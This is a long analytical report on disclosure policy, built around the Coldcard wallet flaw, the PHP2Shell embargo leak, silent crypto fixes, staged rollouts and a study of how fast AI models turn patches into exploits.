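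The warning did not necessarily cause the thefts that followed it. Galaxy found that the first two waves were similar and might have been the work of the same thief. If so, that thief already had an exploit and did not need the advisory to continue. The third wave looked different, so either the first thief had changed tools or someone else was responsible.

Some new attackers almost certainly joined in. Galaxy had initially identified a handful of organised operators, but by 4 August it estimated that at least 15 separate attackers were using the flaw. Part of the increase may be attackers Galaxy had missed earlier, but its statement quoted in The Block's *Bitcoin losses from Coldcard hack could swell to $130 million* (2026) also described new, opportunistic attackers, and it would be surprising if so much publicity had attracted none.

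It is harder to tell which publicity attracted the attackers. The thefts were visible to everyone, and people were discussing Coldcard on social media before Coinkite said anything. On 30 July, the day of the advisory, Block published a technical analysis of the bug, and Coinkite added its own. Attackers could have learned from any of these, so the figures don't show the separate effect of telling owners to move their coins.

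AI probably shortened the time between the news and new attacks. Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #416* (2026), written for Bitcoin developers, reported that several developers immediately reproduced the attack with the help of leading AI models. Other users said models found the fault in the code within 8 and 20 minutes, though WuBlockchain cautions that nobody has independently repeated those tests.

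Coinkite, by contrast, said in *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* that the models it tried after the incident, including Claude Fable, had missed the bug. The results may differ because some testers told the model more about where to look. If so, a warning that names a product and the function that failed may be enough for an attacker with a good model to find the bug, even if the warning contains no technical analysis.

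That weakens the case for leaving out technical details, but doesn't remove it. Owners only needed to know which phrases were weak and how to replace them. Other wallet makers needed more technical detail, and Coinkite said it was publishing quickly so they could check their own code. Block could have sent its analysis to those makers privately and published it a week later. How much that would have helped depends on how many of the 15 or more attackers needed the analysis, which nobody outside that group of attackers knows.

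Silence would almost certainly have been worse, because the first thief was already stealing coins and could automate the thefts. That put h far above the 0.002 at which the embargo in the worked example did well. The warning's benefits are harder to see than its harms, because counts of losses leave out the coins that owners saved. A rise in active Bitcoin addresses hints at the size of those benefits. WuBlockchain cites figures from the analytics firm CryptoQuant that show an increase from about 645,000 on 30 July to nearly 1 million the next day, the most since December 2024. Nobody can tell how many of those addresses belonged to Coldcard owners.

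Better evidence comes from Nunchuk, a wallet service whose customers often use Coldcards. It knows little about its subscribers but requires their email addresses. Nunchuk's *Navigating an Emergency* (2026) says that the company alerted the most affected users by email, phone notification and in-app message, and that 99% of its clients' potentially vulnerable funds had moved to safe addresses within 48 hours. If the share of funds moved matches the share of users who acted, r was about 2.3 per day, compared with about 0.016 for the organisations in Verizon's study of patching.

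Nunchuk reported no losses among its subscribers, but its alerts were not the only reason. The service encourages wallets that need several keys from different makers, so a thief who guessed the Coldcard key still could not take the coins. The company is also describing its own performance. Still, Nunchuk could contact some Coinkite customers whom Coinkite itself could not, and 99% in two days suggests that Baker's pessimism applies mainly where nobody can reach the owners.

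### What made a warning usable

The best warnings began with a clear action. Bitcoin Optech told readers to move funds from Coldcard-generated keys at the top of its newsletter, before its news and any explanation of the bug. Coinkite's first advisory was harder to follow. It offered users a choice of adding a strong passphrase, creating a new seed phrase from at least 99 die rolls, or moving to another Coldcard model. The last option turned out to be unsafe.

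Coinkite also gave mixed signals about urgency. In its open letter, the company told owners to move their funds before reading further and said that "every hour matters". In the advisory, it asked for calm and warned that a rushed move could be a more immediate risk than the flaw. Both pieces of advice were reasonable, since thieves were active but an owner could also lose everything by making a mistake with a new phrase or its backup.

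The updated advisory addressed this with a short sequence of cautious steps. It told owners to install the corrected firmware, create a new phrase, verify its backup, send a small test payment and only then move the rest. They were to keep the old backup until everything had arrived. Someone with just one older device had to switch it back and forth between the two phrases, which is difficult for a frightened person who last used the device years ago.

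Nunchuk reduced the burden by deciding what was most urgent for each group of customers. It first told subscribers to move coins out of the most exposed addresses, which were those they had already spent from. It then contacted owners whose wallets relied entirely on Coldcard keys and helped them individually, and by 11 August 97% of the funds in those wallets had moved. It also added protection for transfers to new wallets, because a thief with the same weak key can try to replace an owner's transaction before the network confirms it.

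People also need a safe way to check whether the warning applies to them. For Coldcard owners, this depended on the firmware running when they created the phrase, possibly years earlier, so they couldn't tell from the current version or the date of purchase. A phrase made on a faulty Coldcard stays weak even if its owner later moved it to another brand of wallet and threw the Coldcard away. Owners could also misread the version numbers, because Coinkite had two separate series of firmware and a higher number in one did not mean that version had the fix.

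Bitcoin Well's *Is your COLDCARD wallet affected?* (2026) used a questionnaire that asked for no sensitive wallet information and kept the answers in the user's browser. Coinspect's Ill Bloom checker was similarly cautious, asking for an address, which is already public and reveals no key. A thief can enter the addresses of rich strangers into a public checker to learn which are worth attacking, but would still need a working exploit to rob them.

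No legitimate check needs the seed phrase. Scammers know that a frightened owner may forget this, and a real emergency gives them a believable reason to write. In *Keep Up With COLDCARD Security Updates*, Coinkite named its blog as the only official source of advisories, gave one address for firmware downloads and promised never to ask for seed words or passphrases. That promise is probably the most useful of the three, because an owner can apply it to any message without working out who sent it.

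The company also told owners not to rely on screenshots, reposts or unsolicited messages. But it had no customer list, so it had to ask friends and relatives to spread the news, and they would naturally use screenshots and reposts. A message that sends owners to the official page fits both needs better than one that repeats the instructions, which may have changed since. The first advisory's advice about the Mk4 was out of date by the next morning.

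Coinkite has since changed how it reaches customers. On 7 August it announced a temporary change to its practice of erasing customer data, and on 18 November it introduced direct security alerts, with a choice of which notices to receive. Because the alerts are voluntary, customers who value their privacy can decide whether to leave an address. But the alerts help only owners who sign up before the next flaw appears, and people who keep a device in a safe-deposit box and ignore the news are probably the least likely to sign up.

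## How does an embargo work, and does it still buy time?

Coinkite learned of its flaw from the thefts, so it could not keep the flaw secret while it prepared a fix. The developers of PHP, a free programming language for building websites, had that option in August 2026. They kept two severe flaws secret for ten weeks, but word got out two days before the planned release. By then, close to 100 companies had been told.

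The flaws, which security researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Few embargoes have protected so many machines, or had to keep flaws secret while so many people had AI models that could search for them.

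### From private report to joint release

An embargo begins with a private report. The security firm Calif started auditing PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find their flaws. On 11 August a Calif researcher told the PHP team about the problem, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

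The team then has to confirm that the flaw is real. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. This takes a lot of time now that AI helps people write reports. Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 CVEs, but it also handled over 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or not reproducible. Calif made confirmation easy by bringing a small working exploit to a meeting.

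Next, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program reserves a number for the flaw. The public entry stays empty until the release date, so the people involved can refer to the flaw without describing it. PHP2Shell has two numbers, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619.

Developers write the patch in private. For PHP2Shell, they had to search PHP's core for every instance of the same kind of mistake, because missing one would have meant another release. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, describes this work in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

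The patch could not go out yet, because the PHP project publishes only source code and most people install a version built by someone else, such as the makers of the Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat operating systems. Others build products on top of those versions. Each distributor needs the patch early enough to build and test its own version. The PHP team also helped prepare fixes for old versions that it no longer supports, while OpenAI and Wiz, a cloud security company, contacted large hosting firms that the team did not know. Cloudflare and similar companies received enough information to write filters that would block attacks on sites whose owners were slow to patch.

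Finally, everyone agrees on a date and publishes their fixes at the same hour. An attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one to see what changed, so a company that publishes first protects its own customers but gives attackers a head start against other companies' customers.

### How long may the secret last?

The finder and the distributors usually set separate time limits. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to produce a patch. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, vendors get seven days instead of 90.

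Linux distributors share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list, where embargoes can last at most 14 days and preferably less than seven. The limit applies only from the day someone posts the flaw to the list, so a project can spend weeks on a patch before telling the distributors. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have long been stricter. They prefer to publish a fix as soon as they have one, and their written policy has allowed a delay of seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

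It makes sense to be strict about the last stage of an embargo, when many people know, because each added party raises the risk of a leak. To take an invented figure, if each party independently had a 1% chance of letting something slip, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten parties and about 63% with 100. Leaving distributors out lowers that risk, but their users then have no fix on release day.

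The best-known large embargo of the last decade ended early, although nobody broke a promise. In June 2017 Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that let one program read another's secrets. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. But part of the fix was a large change to the Linux kernel, whose developers work in public. Outsiders noticed the developers hurrying it through with little explanation, even though it would slow computers down. The technology site The Register worked out much of the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day. Smaller cloud providers that nobody had told in advance had to start work along with everyone else.

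That embargo lasted seven months, and the visible repair revealed the flaw. An earlier embargo, in 2008, avoided this problem by disguising the repair. It covered a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky had found in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Katie Moussouris, who helped gather the companies involved, recalls that working out the flaw from the patches took some skill, and that Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. Even so, a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out (Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*).

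The PHP developers didn't have 13 days to spare at the end of their embargo. They had used 71 days since Calif's report, which is within Project Zero's limit, but they could have started much earlier. One of them had noticed the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had found. Nobody knew then how to exploit it, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons maintained by other people. The security team needed a consensus but couldn't reach one, and it let the work stall and restart for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team has begun moving to majority decisions.

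No outside finder had set a deadline in 2024. The economists' argument for deadlines described earlier, that vendors patch too late when nobody presses them, seems to apply to volunteers and a small foundation about as well as to companies. A deadline would have forced the team to choose between bad repairs, though it would not have made the choice easier.

### How word of PHP2Shell got out

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
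|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software supplier Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Amazon sees the first attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | A request shaped like an attack reaches a security firm's decoy server |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions of PHP |
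| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the joint release |

The leak became public through a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It gave the CVE numbers, rated both flaws at the maximum severity and mentioned how far back the affected versions went, but it didn't describe a method of attack. The person who posted it later said they hadn't known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

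The release date in the post, 22 October, was probably the real plan, although Poireault treats it as an error. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, says the group had been aiming for that Thursday. When the rumour spread on Tuesday, many people immediately began hunting for the flaws, and the PHP maintainers moved the release forward by a day (TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026)).

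The PHP project then publicly confirmed that patches were coming, while distributors were still preparing theirs. About half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video demonstrating an exploit. It soon deleted the video, but copies had already spread on social media.

The next break in the embargo was deliberate. Chainguard, which sells ready-built software packages, had received the patch early as a distributor and published its repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time. According to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons: Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much was already public, and several security companies in the group had confirmed attacks in the wild.

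Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the third reason was false. He said the companies had reported probing and attempted attacks, but no confirmed exploits. He also said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, whereas Lorenc said he had notified the group at once. Neither specified who was told and when, so both statements could be true if Lorenc wrote to a channel the PHP developers were not watching.

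Both sides had accepted the same exception. The PHP project had publicly reserved the right to release early if it saw evidence of active exploitation, and Lorenc says guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow the same. They disagreed about whether failed attempts count as exploitation and who decides. Barnes sides with the PHP Foundation, since someone is always probing and an embargo that ends at the first probe would never last. That seems right for a flaw of this kind. A probe shows that somebody suspects something, which raises the estimate of h, the rate at which attackers reach users, but much less than a successful break-in would.

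Chainguard's decision also created a risk for PHP users who were not its customers. For six hours, anyone could study the repaired program while most PHP users had nothing to install. Chainguard's packages were free for anybody to use, but a website owner who depends on Debian or a hosting company can't easily switch supplier in a morning. Still, nobody has publicly linked an attack to those six hours. People around the world had been hunting for the flaws since the previous afternoon, so it would be hard to separate the effect of Chainguard's release from that of the forum post or Calif's video.

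### A warning with no remedy

For most of a day, website owners knew that PHP had a severe flaw and could not repair it. The national cyber security agencies told them to prepare. The EU's team, CERT-EU, added that anyone who could not patch at once should consider disconnecting their sites from the internet.

Many organisations took their sites offline without waiting. The UK government took down more than 30 services, and the Dutch, German, Belgian and French governments also shut down websites, according to TechTarget. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on 21 October. Banks in Japan disconnected their sites, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs.

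These shutdowns show that a warning can help even when no patch exists, because the owner of a website can always take it offline. That ends the exposure for as long as the site stays down, but it also cuts off everyone who needs the site. A bank can tolerate that for an evening, but probably not for the ten weeks that the PHP developers needed. Some sites would have closed briefly to install the patch anyway, so the leak did not cause all the downtime.

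Even after the release, the patch was slow to reach people. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patched version, and how to tell whether they had it. Operators had faced the same uncertainty with React ten months earlier. A joint release makes the patched version easier to get, since every distributor has a package ready, but an embargo prevents operators from working out in advance whether they run the affected software and how to tell whether it has been patched.

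### What attackers managed to do

Amazon recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, one day after Chainguard's tip-off and three days before the public leak. The timing doesn't show who made the attempt, which could have come from an attacker who found the flaw independently, someone who had heard a rumour, or a member of the embargo group running tests. On the evening of the leak, about seven hours after the CVE numbers appeared, a request resembling an attack reached the decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts.

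Almost none of the exploits in circulation worked. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack by then; the BSI is Germany's cyber security agency. A day later, dozens of experts told the news site The Record the same thing, and said that most of the exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a success and then withdrew the report (Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Dusch checked several screenshots shared as proof and found that those exploits worked only on a specially modified test system.

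Attackers succeeded within days. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reported that by 26 October they had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys. By 29 October the monitoring firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations. More seriously, the security company Dream alleged that a Chinese group had used PHP2Shell together with a second flaw to take over servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Dream had recovered attack software tailored to one maker's firewalls, which suggests a careful attacker with chosen targets. A count of victims may therefore understate the harm.

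*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Both views are hard to test because nobody knows what would have happened to sites that stayed online without a patch.

A rough comparison suggests that the difficulty of the attack did more to limit break-ins than the speed of the defence. At the median pace in Verizon's study, only about 12% of organisations would have patched within eight days. Even if alarm made PHP's users patch several times faster, many servers were probably still unpatched when GreyNoise counted six successful attacks. Filters such as Cloudflare's protected some of them, and GreyNoise cannot see every break-in. But if a reliable exploit for ordinary servers had been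 circulating widely, six would be surprisingly few.

### When a hint is enough

The embargo bought time, but how much depended on what outsiders knew. The flaws stayed secret for about two months while only a few teams knew of them, with no sign of a successful attack. Once people knew there was something to find in PHP, the secret lasted a few days at most.

Chainguard's own discovery is the clearest evidence that, in Moussouris's words, "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers said only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the problem with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt that asked for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The next day it received the full details and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

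Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy the flaw was to find, since that was part of his case for breaking the embargo. His staff also search for flaws for a living, and a chance remark between experts may have conveyed more than it literally said. The account is still plausible, because without a hint, an attacker with a capable model must choose among thousands of programs and doesn't know when to give up. Knowing the program's name removes that choice, and knowing that it has a severe flaw makes it worth repeating a search that fails.

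The PHP developers' experience also suggests this. Earlier in 2026 they had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, yet the Foundation credits the later reports by Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing how dangerous the old problem was. Calif needed 12 days from the start of its audit, while Chainguard, which knew there was something to find, needed an evening. Differences in models, tools and people may explain part of that gap.

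Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave a similar account in August 2026, two months before PHP2Shell. He reported that AI agents had found a flaw from a rumour alone, and that probes had arrived within minutes of a fix becoming visible.

PHP2Shell also shows that a hint can make a flaw easy to find while it remains hard to exploit on ordinary servers. After the forum post, many people knew the name of the program and the rough age of the flaws, and had every reason to hurry. The PHP security team still found no functional public exploit when it released the patches 23 hours later, and most of the exploits that appeared in the following days worked only in the laboratory. A flaw that was easy to exploit once found would not have left that time to release patches.

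This affects how much even well-meaning members of an embargo can safely say. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected vendor and product, along with the deadline, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives no technical details and is meant to help companies further down the supply chain prepare. Such a notice would have helped many PHP distributors, but it would also have revealed about as much as the remark that was enough for Chainguard. For widely used software whose code anyone can read, the risk of announcing the product weeks ahead now seems to outweigh the benefit, although the same notice may be harmless for a product whose code attackers cannot inspect.

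### Should flaws found by AI be public from the start?

Some open-source maintainers go further and argue that if one person's AI model found a flaw, they may as well repair it in public, because anyone else's model can find it too. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat has argued the opposite, that disclosure should remain a human process built on trust.

The maintainers have some strong points in favour of public repair. A private process takes up the time of the few people allowed to see the reports, and AI has multiplied those reports. The PHP team handled more than six useless or duplicate reports for every CVE it published. If reports were public, a finder could check whether someone had already reported a flaw, and more people could help fix it. Public repair would also treat small and large hosting companies alike, whereas an embargo always favours those on the list.

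PHP2Shell fits their description of a discoverable flaw very closely. Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day, according to the PHP Foundation, and Wiz reported a related attack 13 days later. All three groups were using modern tools to look at the same program in the same month. By contrast, RAND's 2017 study of secret exploits found that outsiders discovered less than 1% of such flaws within three months.

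Yet repairing the flaw in public would almost certainly have been a mistake here. No patch existed in August, and the developers needed ten weeks of full-time work to make one and prepare the distributors. During those weeks, attackers could have used the published description to build a reliable exploit, while website owners could have done little except disconnect. In October, attackers had their first successes in about a week.

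The risk of secrecy was that an attacker would find the flaws too. After Calif's report, two other honest teams found the problem independently during the 71 days. If attackers as a group make such discoveries at a tenth of that rate, they would have had about an 18% chance of finding it before the release. One tenth is only a guess, and at an equal rate the chance would be about 86%. But even an attacker who found it would have had to build the difficult exploit alone, while publication would have let all attackers work on it at once.

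So discovery by an AI model is a poor test of whether to keep a flaw secret. It gives some indication of how easily others can find the flaw, but not of how hard the flaw is to exploit or how long a fix will take. Fox's position is stronger for a flaw like PHP2Shell, which was hard to exploit and slow to fix, and whose fix had to go through many parties. The maintainers are right about shallow flaws that any model finds at the first attempt, because an embargo on those mostly adds delay, especially if the project can publish a patch the same day.

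There is also a case for disclosing a flaw before a patch exists if users can protect themselves in the meantime. On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, the PHP project publicly disclosed another flaw that could let outsiders run code, CVE-2026-115560. No patch was ready, but owners could protect themselves by switching off one setting, and anyone who had followed all of Wednesday's advice had already done so. Dusch said that an attack required very particular conditions and that the flaw was minor compared with the earlier one. The project left the fix for its next regular release, and nearly four weeks later *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that it was on its way. The flaw would have been hard to keep secret anyway, because much of the industry had spent the past week searching PHP for flaws.

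Worthwhile embargoes still require trust between people, but PHP2Shell relied on it too heavily. Moussouris points out that each additional finder makes a leak more likely, and finders cannot be left out because they already know about the flaw. But distributors can be told later. Chainguard received the details only four days before the release and still had time to test the fixes, although a supplier with slower procedures might not have.

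The group could also have agreed in advance on what would end the embargo. A workable rule might require a confirmed break-in or a functional public exploit, and specify who decides and how distributors with unfinished packages would be told. Lorenc and Adermann would then have had to argue only about whether the evidence met the rule, and they could have done so on Tuesday night, before anyone had published the fix.

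## Do silent fixes and staged rollouts protect users?

The PHP developers announced the flaws on the day they released the patch. Developers who fear that an announcement will help attackers sometimes release a fix without one, as if it were a routine update. Others announce the fix but release it to a few users at a time, in case it is faulty. Both practices work best when attackers are slow to work out what changed.

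### Zcash's eight months of silence

On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, noticed a mathematical mistake in a paper that the currency's privacy features relied on. An attacker who understood the mistake could have created unlimited counterfeit coins without being detected, because Zcash can hide transaction details.

According to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019), the company told no outsiders about the flaw. Four insiders added the fix to an already planned network upgrade, which took effect on 28 October. They also removed a file from the web that an attacker would have needed, and invented a cover story for its absence. The company announced the flaw publicly on 5 February 2019 and told Zcash users that they didn't need to do anything (quoted in SiliconANGLE,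 2019).

People who ran Zcash's software had to install the upgrade anyway to stay on the network, so the fix reached all of them at once without a warning that could have alerted attackers. Apparently no one exploited the flaw. The company's chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, said that very few people knew the cryptography well enough to find it and that his team had seen no suspiciously large transfers, but the company admitted that it could not be certain no one had used it.

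On 13 November the company told Komodo and Horizen, the two largest other currencies that used the same cryptography, about the flaw and gave them up to 90 days before it would publish. Smaller projects learned of the flaw only when it became public. One of them, Bitcoin Private, whose coins were worth $18 million, apparently still had the flaw that day, so the people who held its coins got a public warning but no fix.

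Wilcox said he had not wanted to tell more people until most of the money at risk was safe. His caution was reasonable. In 2017 the developers of another currency, Monero, disguised their fix for a counterfeiting flaw and then privately told other projects that shared it. Almost immediately, someone used the flaw to create 693 million coins in one of those currencies, Bytecoin.

MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company’s covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* (2019) suggests that a secret fix would have caused less controversy at a traditional software company. People who hold a currency have money at stake, and for eight months four insiders knew about a bug whose disclosure would have moved the price.

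### Telling part of the truth

Bitcoin's developers faced a similar problem in September 2018, but they had no planned upgrade in which to hide the fix. Someone anonymously reported a flaw that let an attacker crash computers running Bitcoin's software. The developers realised that the flaw also let an attacker create coins out of nothing. They released a fix the next day and described only the crash, which was serious enough to make people install the update. Two days later a post on a public forum revealed that attackers could also create coins, and the developers published the full details.

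Unlike silence, a half-truth gives users a reason to act, and it draws attackers' attention to the less valuable target. But users who remember it may doubt the developers the next time they call a fault minor.

A disguised repair is also easier to spot than it may seem. Cory Fields's *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies* describes how he found a flaw in Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency derived from Bitcoin, in April 2018. Fields, who works on Bitcoin's software at MIT, regularly read other projects' code changes. One change looked risky, and he found a mistake in it in less than ten minutes. The mistake could have split the currency in two, because computers running the new version would have accepted a transaction that all others rejected. Nearly half the network had already upgraded, so there was no obvious majority for everyone to join.

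Fields reported the flaw anonymously because he feared for his safety. If someone else found and exploited it, a signed report would prove that he had known how to do the same. The project had no security policy and no published encryption key, so he had to ask for a key using a throwaway account on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. GitHub then flagged the account. He didn't know whether his report had arrived until about two days later, when the developers posted a fix while hiding its purpose. They told the public about the flaw on 7 May.

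The silent fix worked, but an attacker who read the same things as Fields could have noticed it. When anyone can read a program's code, a silent fix mainly hides the flaw from people who don't read code, a group that includes almost all users but few capable attackers.

### When users don't know they need the fix

A silent fix can leave users exposed when updating is optional, as happened with Geth, Ethereum's most popular software. In July 2020 Geth's developers repaired a flaw that could make different versions disagree about the ledger. They didn't announce it, fearing that someone would use the news to split the network on purpose. On 11 November a transaction triggered the disagreement, and computers still running old versions ended up on a separate chain. Some of them belonged to Infura, a company that many wallets and exchanges relied on to reach Ethereum. Its service failed for hours,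 and several exchanges paused withdrawals. The fix had been available for almost four months, but nobody had told Infura that it was urgent.

Bitcoin's developers kept another flaw secret for even longer. It let an attacker overload the memory of computers on the network, and the developers fixed it in the summer of 2018 without explaining what they had fixed. The details came out only two years later, after another engineer found the same flaw in a different currency, Decred. By then the secrecy had long since stopped protecting Bitcoin's users, most of whom had updated, and it had kept other projects from checking their own code.

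Specialists in cryptocurrency security have concluded that obscurity and even white lies can be justified while users are exposed, but developers should correct the record once the danger is over. They also advise projects to publish a security contact and an encryption key, which would have spared Fields most of his trouble, and to work with competitors who share their code. They want a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, because someone who finds a flaw can't easily judge which of several hostile projects to trust. Ordinary open-source software now has something similar. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June 2026 to give critical projects a shared response team and a standard disclosure process.

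Zcash had to act much faster on a second counterfeiting flaw in 2026. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby write that Taylor Hornby, a security engineer hired to search for such flaws, found it on 29 May using Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. The flaw had survived four years of expert scrutiny. The Defiant reports that private talks with exchanges and miners, who add transactions to the ledger, began on 31 May. On 2 June an emergency update switched off the affected kind of transaction, and on 3 June another restored it with the flaw repaired.

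The first Zcash update was meant to limit the danger without revealing the whole problem, according to a statement quoted by HODL FM. The flaw had to stay secret for five days instead of eight months. Developers probably shouldn't count on more than five days when others can search for flaws with the same model, although Hornby also had custom tools and knew Zcash well. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting* reports that the currency's price fell 31% after the disclosure. Developers who own coins therefore have a financial reason to stay silent even when silence no longer helps users.

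### How a staged rollout works

A vendor that stages an update first sends it to a small group, perhaps 1% of devices, and watches for crashes and complaints. If nothing goes wrong, it sends the update to a larger group, and so on until everyone has it. If something breaks, the vendor stops the rollout, and most users never receive the faulty version. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to customers around the world without staging it, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

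When a vendor releases a security patch in stages, an attacker can study the first group's copy to learn what the vendor repaired while later groups are still running the flawed version. Suppose a vendor updates 1% of devices on the first day, another 9% after two days, 40% after four days and the remaining half after a week. The average device then waits a little over five days. If attackers need a month to build an exploit, the delay does no harm, but if they need half a day, the average device is exposed for nearly five days.

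Staging may still be worthwhile if faulty updates are common enough. Suppose one update in 200 would cripple every device, and the first group to receive it always reveals the fault in time. Staging then saves about 0.5% of devices per update on average. If attackers broke into 0.1% of exposed devices each day, a week of staging would let them break into about as many. These figures are invented, and the comparison treats a crippled device and a hacked one as equally bad. Still, the figures suggest that a week of staging suits most updates but is too slow for a flaw that attackers are eager to exploit.

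### How fast can AI turn a patch into an exploit?

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Anthropic security researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how quickly AI models could learn enough from a patch to attack people who had not installed it. They used patches that were already public and ran the models on isolated test machines. The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

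The first test covered 18 patches to the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The next best model, Opus 4.8, built two. Firefox's repairs appear in public code before they reach users, who would have been vulnerable to these exploits in the meantime. The median gap for these patches was 19 days, which is short by industry standards.

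The second test covered 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those.

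Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This slightly overstates their results, since the model failed on more than half the patches and the Firefox exploits took 12 hours. The tests also left out much of a real attack. The Firefox test did not use the whole browser, the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the computer, and attackers must still find victims and avoid detection. These limits may explain why VulnCheck's median gap between publication and attack was still 80 days in the first half of 2026.

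Even so, turning a patch into an exploit, the slowest step in many attacks, has become much faster, and rollout schedules have not kept up. Xiao and colleagues give a fairly fast example, the typical timetable of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' computers in stages. It takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet and does not force a restart until day 11. They calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those computers received the patch. They conclude that monthly releases and multi-week staged rollouts rest on the outdated assumption that writing an exploit from a patch takes scarce experts weeks.

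Vendors can keep staged rollouts but shorten the stages. Releasing a fix to 1% of users first can reveal a serious crash within hours if the vendor is watching, and everyone else could get the fix the same day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Shorter stages help less with hospital equipment and factory controls, which often can't be restarted outside a fixed maintenance period.

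### Giving defenders the model first

An AI company can also stage access to a model that is good at finding flaws. It does this hoping to delay attackers, whereas a staged update delays protection for users who need it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would not make its model Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic instead offered it to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

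Project participants found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

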